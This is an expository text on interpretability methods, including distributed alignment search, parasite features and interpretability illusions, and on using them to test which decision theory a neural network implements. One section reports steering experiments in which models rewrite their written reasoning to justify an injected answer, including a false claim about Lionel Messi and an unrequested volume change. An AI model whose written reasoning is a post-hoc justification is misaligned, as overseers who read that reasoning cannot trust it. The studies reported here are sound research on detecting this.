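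Khanzadeh and colleagues trained networks that learned the wrong one of two correlated features. Their images contain three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the label states whether that digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit so that its color and shape could disagree, the networks departed from the shape-based answer on 26% of the edits, because they had learned to use color.

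More images of the same kind would not have helped, but when one digit in ten had a random color, the error fell to 3% as the training data grew. By analogy, a network trained only on stories about perfect predictors may never have learned to represent the act and the forecast separately, in which case the experimenter cannot separate them.

### When none of the candidates is right

Khanzadeh and colleagues give a procedure for finding discriminating interventions. It keeps a list of candidate algorithms, picks an intervention on which they disagree, runs it on the network and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention up to a chosen size separates the remaining candidates. In their main experiment, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Random testing changed the images about eight times as much.

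The result is reliable only if the right algorithm was on the list. The researchers built three networks that bypassed a unit every candidate relied on. The candidates all predicted the same effect from changing that unit, so their disagreements gave no reason to test that prediction. When the procedure could intervene on the unit and make fairly large changes, 97% of its runs accepted a wrong algorithm. Adding 20 random interventions exposed 69% of these mistakes.

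A test of decision theories can fail in the same way. Suppose a network picks whichever act makes the good state more likely and ignores *k*. When a common cause explains the correlation, EDT disagrees with CDT only if the correlation is strong enough to outweigh *k*, and in those cases this network always gives EDT's answer. It would therefore match EDT on 100% of the discriminating pairs, including the mirror-image ones. The swap from the beginning of this section would expose the mismatch, because after *p* is lowered from 0.95 to 0.8 in the base, the answer should be B under both EDT and CDT, but this network still answers A. Easy pairs can't distinguish the two theories, but they can show that a network follows neither, so an experimenter should include a random sample of them and report the score on them separately.

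## Finding the algorithm's variables inside the network

A discriminating pair specifies what should happen when one variable changes, but to change it, the experimenter has to know which activations hold it. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. Alpaca, the model in *Interpretability at Scale*, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. Experimenters usually choose a layer and a token first, then look for the variable within that list.

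### Choosing a layer and a token

Each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so no activation before the words "right 95% of the time" can hold that probability. If the network implements the candidate algorithm, it computes dependence weights and then uses them to value each act, so the weights should appear in earlier layers than the values.

The simplest way to test whether a place in the network holds a variable is whole-activation patching, in which the experimenter copies all the activations for one token at one layer from the source run into the base run. Because this is an interchange intervention on everything those activations encode, it can hide the variable. In the scaled-down Newcomb's problem, the base has *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8, the source has *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 2, and conditional expected utility favours A in both. Suppose one token holds both *p* and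 *k*. Copying all its activations gives the network the source's problem, in which A has a conditional expected utility of 8 against 4 for the alternative, so the network still chooses A. The unchanged choice makes it look as if the token doesn't hold the variable, even though it does.

At this stage it is better to use a source that leads to a different choice, such as *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 8, which favours B. Copying any list that carries *p* should change the choice from A to B, but so should copying a list that carries only the finished answer. Patching therefore identifies candidate places without showing what they hold. The original pair becomes useful again once the experimenter can swap *p* without *k*.

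*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens this search by comparing the effects of swaps. It swaps each variable of the candidate algorithm across many pairs of inputs and records how the output changes, then does the same for each place in the network that might hold a variable. If swapping *p* should flip the choice on only the first and fourth pairs, a place where swaps flip the choice on only those pairs is a good match. A technique called optimal transport matches all the variables to all the places together, minimizing the total mismatch, and the experimenter then examines the best places more closely.

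They tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, using multiple-choice questions such as which lettered option gives the colour of the sky. The candidate algorithm finds the position of the right option and then reads off its letter. In one run, the best match for the position was in layer 17 and the best match for the letter in layer 24, the same order in which the algorithm computes them. Choosing the layer this way shortened the whole search from 510 minutes to 25, while average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell only from 0.896 to 0.875.

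### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns the rotation that separates a variable from everything else in a list of activations. For one variable, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token and the number of coordinates to give the variable.
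2. Start with any orthogonal matrix R, which turns or reflects the list of activations without stretching it.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both lists of activations by R.
4. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, undo the rotation and let the later layers run.
5. Swap the variable in the candidate algorithm and note the output.
6. Adjust R so that the network gives that output a higher probability, and repeat with other pairs.
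7. Fix R and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The swap in step 4 is

h′ = R⁻¹(m ⊙ R·h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R·h_base)

Here *h* is a list of activations, *m* is 1 for the variable's coordinates and 0 for all others, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (2, 1) on the base and (1, 3) on the source. If R measures activity along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the rotated coordinates are (2, −1) for the base and (3, 1) for the source. If the variable is assigned the first coordinate, replacing the base's value with the source's gives (3, −1), and undoing the rotation gives activations of (2.6, 1.8). Both neurons' activations have changed, but the second rotated coordinate is still −1.

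Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. On the original Newcomb pair, swapping *p* makes the algorithm output B. If the network gives B a probability of 0.3 after the matching swap, the error is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. A rotation that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the error to 0.11. Because the algorithm's output is the training target, DAS needs a candidate algorithm from the start, and an experimenter comparing EDT with CDT must train a separate rotation for each.

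Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks trained on the equality task described earlier. In a layer of 16 neurons, the best match they found by trying groups of neurons had an IIA of 0.60. DAS reached 0.88 with one coordinate, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the last step also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing. Training a rotation to fit the wrong algorithm can therefore fail.

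Coordinates that match one of the algorithm's variables may still break down into simpler variables. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an earlier language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found 256 coordinates that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then learned a second rotation inside those coordinates and found that it could swap the identity of one word alone, with an IIA of 0.98. The coordinates therefore held the identities of the two words, and BERT still had to compute the relation between them.

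The same thing could happen with expected utility. Coordinates that seem to hold "the value of A" might instead hold *p* and the prize separately, not yet multiplied. An experimenter can check by trying to learn a second rotation that swaps *p* inside them. If this succeeds, the network has brought *p* and the prize together at that point but has not yet computed the value.

### Later search methods

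In DAS, the experimenter chooses the number of coordinates. With 1,024 activations, trying every size would take 1,024 training runs. Boundless DAS, the method in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each variable a block of coordinates with movable boundaries. Early in training the boundaries are soft, so if a block ends at coordinate 10, coordinate 12 still takes about 12% of its value from the source. The boundaries sharpen as training continues, until each coordinate is either wholly inside the block or wholly outside it.

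The researchers applied it to Alpaca on the price-bracket task described earlier. They searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also trained on the token just before the amount, where no variable should appear. Two algorithms that check the amount against the bracket's boundaries reached an IIA of at least 0.85, which is Alpaca's accuracy on the task. An algorithm that measures the distance from the middle of the bracket and one that stores the bracket as a whole both peaked at about 0.72. These were poor matches, since a random rotation scores about 0.60 for those two algorithms.

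HyperDAS, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a further successor, uses a second network to choose where to look for the variables. Other methods find directions without using a candidate algorithm. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which uses these two methods and DAS to study addition in Llama models, treats all three as the same kind of tool because each computes a feature by projecting activations onto a line.

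On the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues report an average IIA of 0.896 for DAS, 0.857 for a selection of principal components and 0.756 for a selection of autoencoder features. DAS does slightly better than principal components, but its directions can be fitted to whichever algorithm the experimenter hopes to find.

Researchers can also start from the network and look for the algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known method for learning causal graphs recovers a causal abstraction when many low-level variables do similar jobs, and applies the method to a network that does arithmetic. This could help when a network follows none of the decision theories on the experimenter's list, but the experimenter would still have to work out what the discovered variables mean.

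### Decisions and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a decision variable could be stored in more places. The network might select an act while processing the prompt and then write a justification. It might instead compute the probability weights in the text, writing "the chance that my twin cooperates is 0.95" and reading the number back later, or it might do some of each.

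In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, an ICML workshop paper, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a model's activations already encode its answer before it writes out its reasoning. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final answer.

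They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but on logical deduction it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The models seem to have computed more of the answer in the text when they could not compute it beforehand.

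To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. The conference listing for *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that over 50% of answers flipped. This needs to be compared with steering in random directions, because a model disrupted enough to guess would also flip half its answers to yes-or-no questions. Random directions did approach 50% at high strengths. The probe's direction always flipped more answers, by the widest margin in the two largest models, so it carries information specific to the answer.

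When steered, the models often changed their reasoning to fit the new answer. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so part of the effect may have come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at that point.

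Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms. These models often computed an answer in advance but changed it when the text supported a different one, so both the earlier computation and the text affected the final answer.

Models trained to reason give mixed results. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues could predict answers in advance with an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool such as a search engine. A probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks before either model began writing its reasoning.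 Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song but had no tool for playing music. When steered, it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

These studies locate a verdict in the network but don't show how the network reached it. An early signal for "cooperate" would fit EDT, FDT or a habit of cooperating with copies. Cox and colleagues suspect that their probes pick up general concepts such as "impossible", which happen to settle the answer in context. An experimenter testing a decision theory has to find the weights and values behind the verdict, looking both before the network writes its text and in the text itself.

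An experimenter can test whether the model takes *p* from the prompt's activations or from its written reasoning by making the two disagree. Suppose a model reads the base prompt, writes that *p* is 0.95 and chooses A. The experimenter inserts the source prompt's value of 0.8 into the base prompt's activations but keeps the written reasoning fixed. If the answer changes to B, the model takes *p* from the prompt's activations. If it stays at A, the experimenter can restore those activations and change the written number to 0.8, along with the sums that depend on it. A change to B would then show that the model uses the text.

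Fixing the text also makes it possible to line up the tokens for a swap. When a model writes freely, its reasoning about the source differs in wording and length from its reasoning about the base, so the tokens don't line up. But if the model would not have written the fixed text itself, it may process that text differently from its own.

### Variables that a rotation cannot find

All the search methods so far assume that some set of straight directions holds the variable, but a network may not store it that way. Suppose a network packs *p* and *k* into a single activation, whose first digit represents *p* and second represents *k*. The base, *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 7, is stored as 97, and the source, *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 2, is stored as 72. Both lead to A. Replacing only the base's *p* with the source's should give 77 and lead to B, since A would be worth 7 and B would be worth 10. But with only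 one number to rotate, DAS can only keep 97 or replace it with 72. It would never produce B, and the experimenter might conclude that the network has no such variable.

How often networks store causal variables non-linearly is uncertain. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks that do, including some trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that did. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate if the experimenter gives the variable two coordinates.

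One remedy is to replace the rotation with a more flexible re-coding. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations in complicated ways and exactly undo the transformation after a swap. But their theorem, described earlier, implies that if the re-coding is unrestricted, any algorithm is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that gives the same answers and meets a few other conditions.

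The proof builds the re-coding one layer at a time:

1. There are only countably many possible texts, so only countably many patterns of activations ever arise, even counting the swaps. A list of real numbers can take uncountably many values, which leaves almost all patterns unused.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. The re-coding can therefore give each pattern a different number in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole prompt and fixes the value of every variable in the algorithm.
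3. A swap puts together coordinates from two prompts, which makes a code that no ordinary run produces. The re-coding can send that code to any unused pattern. Every output is reachable from every layer, so some unused pattern leads to the output that the algorithm requires, and the re-coding sends it there.

The other two conditions ensure that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network and the algorithm agree when nothing is swapped. For the original Newcomb pair, the construction takes a code for the source's prompt, puts it in the place for *p*, and maps the combination to some pattern from which the network outputs B. The network never compares 8 with 10, because whoever built the re-coding made that comparison in advance.

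The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely keep different inputs distinct when their weights are random, although the proof ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. Some models may be unable to produce some words in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

Requiring the network and the algorithm to give the same answers still rules out some algorithms. A network that takes one box in an ordinary Newcomb's problem cannot match a CDT algorithm that takes two, but the experimenter could learn that just by observing the network's choices.

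### How the experiments compare

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such re-codings, starting with the equality task and a small three-layer network. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the flexible re-coding, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the method. The most complex re-coding reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

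The untrained language models mentioned earlier, which matched the algorithm perfectly, came from Pythia, a family whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but the flexible re-coding matched the algorithm to all four.

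The tools differ most clearly over the training of the largest model, which began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer re-coding gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before training began, so its score carried no information about what the model had learned. The IIA for a rotation rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

On the equality task, the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every type of re-coding, even the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network they used for re-coding was too small for that algorithm, since further tests suggested that the activations do identify the object. A failure with a powerful re-coding may therefore be due to the re-coding's size and be only weak evidence about the network being studied.

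### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

The theorem resembles Putnam's objection that almost any object carries out almost any computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued this for finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states. Suppose one such machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun for four minutes is in a slightly different condition each minute. If we call its conditions in the first and third minutes "A" and those in the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the machine's states in order.

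Requiring a system to have the right inputs and outputs limits this relabelling. But Putnam held that such a system would still implement every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, so claims about its internal states would add nothing to claims about its behaviour. Sutter and colleagues reach the same position for neural networks, where the corresponding requirement is that the network solve the task.

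David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement a computation, a system must also be disposed to behave correctly in circumstances that never arise. Putnam's labels cover one history of the rock and don't specify what would have followed if it had started in a different state. Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak for simple automata, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial to record its starting state could meet it. He therefore also required the computation's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate physical part, and the parts to affect one another as the computation specifies, whatever values they have.

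Interchange interventions test Chalmers's first demand, because they show what the network does after a change that its ordinary inputs don't produce. Constructive abstraction also imposes his second demand by requiring a separate group of neurons for each variable. An unrestricted re-coding drops that second demand. In Sutter and colleagues' construction, each coordinate depends on the whole layer and identifies the whole input, so the coordinates aren't separate parts. Rotations are an intermediate case, because each coordinate can depend on every neuron, but only as a weighted sum. Chalmers's reply supports limiting the re-coding but doesn't determine where the limit should be.

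### Choosing how powerful the map should be

An experimenter who allows only rotations may miss a variable that the network uses, as with the packed digits, but allowing any re-coding may create a variable that the network lacks. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. They recommend rotations when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the re-coding's complexity and its accuracy. They thought the Pythia results suggested linear storage but could not support that intuition with an argument. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn a task, and this needs to be checked separately.

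Testing a re-coding on new inputs helps somewhat. Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes that a perfect re-coding exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on inputs outside that data. They describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a re-coding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. The re-coding did generalise to new sentences that used familiar names, so an ordinary train-test split would have missed the problem.

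To test for a decision theory, the experimenter could train the map on problems about boxes and test it on problems about twins, as suggested earlier, or train it on some combinations of *p* and *k* and test it on others. The map might work on the new cases if it had found the network's own estimate of *p*, but there would be no reason to expect this if it had only captured which activations lead to B in the training cases.

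The experimenter can also train maps of increasing complexity on the network and on a copy with random weights. If a rotation reaches 95% on the trained network and 55% on the random one, the rotation is using structure that training produced. If an eight-layer re-coding reaches 99% on both, its score isn't evidence that the network learned the variable. If only powerful re-codings succeed, the experimenter can't tell whether the network stores the variable in a complicated way or the re-coding created it, but the failure of the rotations doesn't show that the network lacks the variable.

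## Checking that a high score is not an artefact

A high score can be an artefact even when the alignment map is restricted to rotations. A rotation lets the experimenter swap activity along any direction, including one that combines a quantity the network records but never uses with another that could change the output but normally stays constant. Swapping activity along that direction then changes the output much as swapping a real variable would.

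### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network that copies its input, *x*. The network stores *x* in three neurons as (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals *x*. Only the third neuron passes *x* to the output. The first is not connected to the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

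Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third neuron gives 5, as it should. But swapping activity along the direction halfway between the first two neurons turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron and adds half of it to the dormant one. An experimenter who tried only this direction would conclude that the network stores its number there.

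Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a larger case in GPT-2 Small. As in the Pythia experiment, the model had to name the person who receives something, in a sentence that repeats the giver's name. Earlier research had found that parts of layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and parts of later layers use that signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8, which processes each token separately, contributes very little.

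Distributed alignment search (DAS) still found a direction in that block that seemed to hold the position. The table compares it with a direction in the main stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. Each percentage is how much a swap reduces GPT-2's preference for the right name. Above 100%, GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average.

| | Direction found by DAS | Without its disconnected part | All activations in that place |
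|---|---|---|---|
| **Feed-forward block** | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| **Main stream** | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The direction in the block loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Neither happens in the main stream. Makelov and colleagues also found a stronger direction in the block after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

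They expect such directions to be common. The block turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. Those dimensions contain many disconnected directions, some of which could happen to separate the inputs.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how a network stores information, and argue that checking for a disconnected part can lead researchers to reject good explanations. In the copying network, only the third neuron carries the input to the output, yet its direction also has a disconnected part, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and swapped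 along the rest, the output rose from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full rise to 5.

That figure depends on whether the vector's length is restored after removing the disconnected part, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues did not restore it. They expected restoring it to increase the loss, but the arithmetic gives an output of exactly 5. The mixed direction then gives 5 as well, because a network with one output reads its neurons along only one direction. Without restoring the length, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the neuron that performs the computation. The check therefore can't identify the right direction in this network with or without restoring the length, which supports their broader point.

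Wu and colleagues interpret the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the direction in the feed-forward block flipped only 4.2% of answers on a task where GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time. They also point out that the preference measure can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect still matters because networks often spread a signal over several parts, and three parts like this one would flip the answer.

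Wu and colleagues are more persuasive here, at least for tests that use interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A direction that changes 4% of choices would fail such a test, so the GPT-2 case is not an example of a false variable with a high score.

### Activations the network never produces

Swaps can also put a network into states that it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps will produce activations outside the ordinary range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods, including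 a later version of DAS, produce such activations.

Some departures from the network's normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others open what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one small network, a neuron stays at 0 on every ordinary input of class A or class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B inputs changes the network's answer to A, but only by switching on that neuron. The result seems to confirm the hypothesis, although the network never uses that neuron to recognise class A.

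A swap can also leave the answer correct in one context and change it in another. An experimenter could rule this out only by testing every context.

One remedy is to compare the altered activations with natural ones. In the scaled-down Newcomb's problem, inserting *p* = 0.8 into a prompt with *k* = 8 should produce activations like those from an ordinary prompt with both values. Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added term that rewards this resemblance. At low strengths, the term reduced how far a language model's altered activations departed from natural ones, without lowering IIA. In artificial data, maps with smaller departures also worked better on unfamiliar classes. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

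Some tests of functional decision theory (FDT) have no natural state to compare with. For example, a test might change the agent's act but not its procedure's output, and no ordinary prompt about exact twins produces that combination. The prompts in which the agent's hand slips could supply natural examples.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a false variable can pass with a high score. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet an alignment map can join this neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the joined direction then changes "is" to "are".

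A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that lack it. A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way. A parasite feature joins the two although the network itself does not use the feature to control that output. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. **A steering direction exists.** Above a threshold *t* along this direction, the network gives one output, and below −*t* it gives the other.
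2. **A discriminative direction exists.** Every input with the feature lies above *d* along this direction, and every input without it lies below −*d*.
3. **The groups are far enough apart.** The two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

Here the gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and a steering threshold, and max is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero along the steering direction. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs in the same group.

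Under these assumptions, there is an invertible linear map for which a swap between groups always produces the output for the source's group, and a swap within a group never changes the output. If the network already agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, it will then pass every swap.

When the two directions are at right angles, the map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a number λ, and adds the result along the steering direction. If λ is below gap / spread, a source can't push a base from the same group across a threshold. If λ is above (max + t) / 2d, a source always pushes a base from a different group across one. The third assumption guarantees that some λ meets both conditions.

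A rotation can't amplify the difference in this way, so the corresponding theorem for rotations needs stricter assumptions, including that *d* exceeds max + *t*. Rotations are therefore less vulnerable to parasites, but not immune. The earlier theorem concerned unrestricted maps, whereas a parasite needs only a linear map and two suitable directions.

### Gender, verbs and carried digits

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasites in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activations, stretches them within one plane, and swaps one of that plane's two coordinates.

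The first experiment used Pythia-1b and a rule that English doesn't have, in which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the flexible map made the subject's gender control the verb's number in new pairs, most strongly in the fourth layer that the researchers report. Rotations had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold at its best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT2-medium, both raised the odds 12- to 13-fold. Rotations may therefore have found a parasite there, although the researchers leave the explanation open.

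The second experiment tested a more plausible variable. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether 7 + 4 produces a carried 1. If so, inserting the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not find such a variable, but the flexible map found one in layer 20 that changed the answers as the algorithm predicted.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the whole plane from the activations. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of such sums involve a carry, so a network that relied on this plane should have made many more mistakes.

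A small drop after removing the plane is strong evidence that the network doesn't need it, but doesn't prove that the network never uses it, because language models can compensate for missing parts.

They also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the output. In both parasite cases, the ordinary inputs formed two groups along one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change. Moving at right angles to that diagonal changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the inputs and change the output.

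This orthogonality diagnostic is useful, but it can miss parasites because they don't have to involve perpendicular directions. Comparing altered activations with natural ones can miss them too, because the steering direction may be active in ordinary use. The swap may then produce a state that the network often reaches from other inputs.

### How a false dependence weight could arise

The same thing could happen in a test of decision theories, although this is a hypothesis rather than an experimental result. Suppose a network has learned to take one box whenever a story resembles Newcomb's problem, but to take both if a coin toss determined what was in the opaque box. The network computes no probabilities, but its activations encode whether the story includes a predictor.

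Along the direction that records this, predictor stories lie between 1.1 and 1.3 and coin stories between −1.3 and −1.1. Along a direction that steers the choice, predictor stories lie between 2 and 3 and coin stories between −3 and −2. The network takes one box when the value along this second direction is above 1 and both boxes when it is below −1. With *d* = 1 and *t* = 1, the left side of the condition is 1 / 0.2 = 5 and the right side is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so a parasite exists.

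With λ = 3, inserting the predictor coordinate into a coin story moves the network at least 6.6 towards one-boxing, enough to flip any of its choices. Swaps between two predictor stories move it by at most 0.6 and flip none. Evidential decision theory (EDT) predicts the same results if the swap raises the weight on "the box is full if I take one box" from 0.5 to, say, 0.95. The experimenter would therefore wrongly conclude that the network has a dependence weight.

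Discriminating pairs make this harder but do not rule it out. The shortcut described earlier chooses A when *p* exceeds 0.5 + *k*/20. Suppose one layer holds the margin, *p* − 0.5 − *k*/20, and a leftover copy of *p* that later layers ignore. On the base prompt, with *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 8, the margin is 0.05.

A linear map could read the leftover copy and add half of any change in it to the margin. A source with *p* = 0.8 would make the margin 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025, so the network would choose B. A source with *p* = 0.88 would make it 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015, so the network would choose A. These two results were supposed to identify neurons that hold the value of A, but this network never computes that value.

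Changing the prize would expose the mistake. If the source has a prize of 20 and *p* = 0.44, A is worth 8.8, so inserting that value into the base should leave the choice at A. The parasite responds only to the 0.51 drop in *p*, so it switches to B.

### Controls for false variables

No single control catches every kind of false match.

| Control | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
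| **The same search on a network with random weights** | A map that does the computation itself | A parasite built from directions that the network learned |
| **The same search for an absurd algorithm** | A map that can link almost any feature to the choice | An error peculiar to the real candidate |
| **Ablation** | A variable the network can do without | An unused variable whose removal disturbs something else |
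| **New types of problem** | A map fitted to the training stories | A parasite whose directions work in both types |
| **A network built to run a known rule** | A search method that gives wrong answers | Difficulties that arise only in larger, less tidy networks |

Sutter and colleagues tested absurd algorithms using the carry variable. Carrying a 1 changes the answer by 10, but they trained the map to make "carry" change Llama's answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. The map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every number, so success at changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that Llama implements the real algorithm.

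For a decision problem, an experimenter could test an algorithm in which the dependence weight is 0.95 if the opaque box is red and 0.5 if it is blue. The network should ignore the colour when it chooses. If the map reaches an IIA of 95% for EDT and 93% for this colour rule, the high score for EDT is weak evidence about how the network makes decisions.

The control that uses new problems should change the type of problem or the prize, not only the names or other wording. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a map to make whether Llama judged a review positive or negative depend on its subject, entertainment or food. The map still worked with nouns and adjectives absent from its training, making the intended judgement 37 times as likely relative to the other.

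Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change facts, such as the city a model gives for the Eiffel Tower, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues criticise this as a more basic failure to separate training from testing. They argue that such a direction may match only a trivial algorithm that returns the answer for the source input.

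For decisions, ablation gives a more specific prediction than a fall in accuracy. With *k* = 8, EDT chooses A when *p* = 0.95 and B when *p* = 0.8. If the experimenter replaces the dependence weights with their averages, a network that relies on them should make the same choice on both prompts but still respond to large changes in *k*. Removing random subspaces of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from general disruption. If ablation doesn't change the choices, the experimenter should look for backup copies of the weights before concluding that the network doesn't use them.

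### Networks with known answers

An experimenter can also try the procedure on a network whose algorithm they already know. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one way to build such a network, called interchange intervention training. Unlike DAS, it keeps the map fixed and adjusts the network. The experimenter assigns neurons to a variable in the algorithm, swaps their activations between inputs, and trains the network to give the output that the algorithm gives after the matching swap.

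Their example is a network that should return "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Two neurons each respond mainly to one input, and the network returns "true" if the neurons' values add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. But the first neuron holds 0.45 when only the first input is true, and the second holds 0.5 when only the second is true. Combining those two values in one run gives a sum of 0.95, so the network returns "false" when the algorithm returns "true". The network matches the algorithm on 26 of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. A single training update raised this to 100%.

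Geiger and colleagues prove that an algorithm with one intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network if the training error over all swaps of that variable reaches zero. Expected utility has several intermediate variables, so the experimenter should also train on swaps of more than one variable at once. InterpBench, a public collection of small transformers with known algorithms, uses a stricter version of the method that also trains the parts of the network not assigned to any variable to have no effect on the output.

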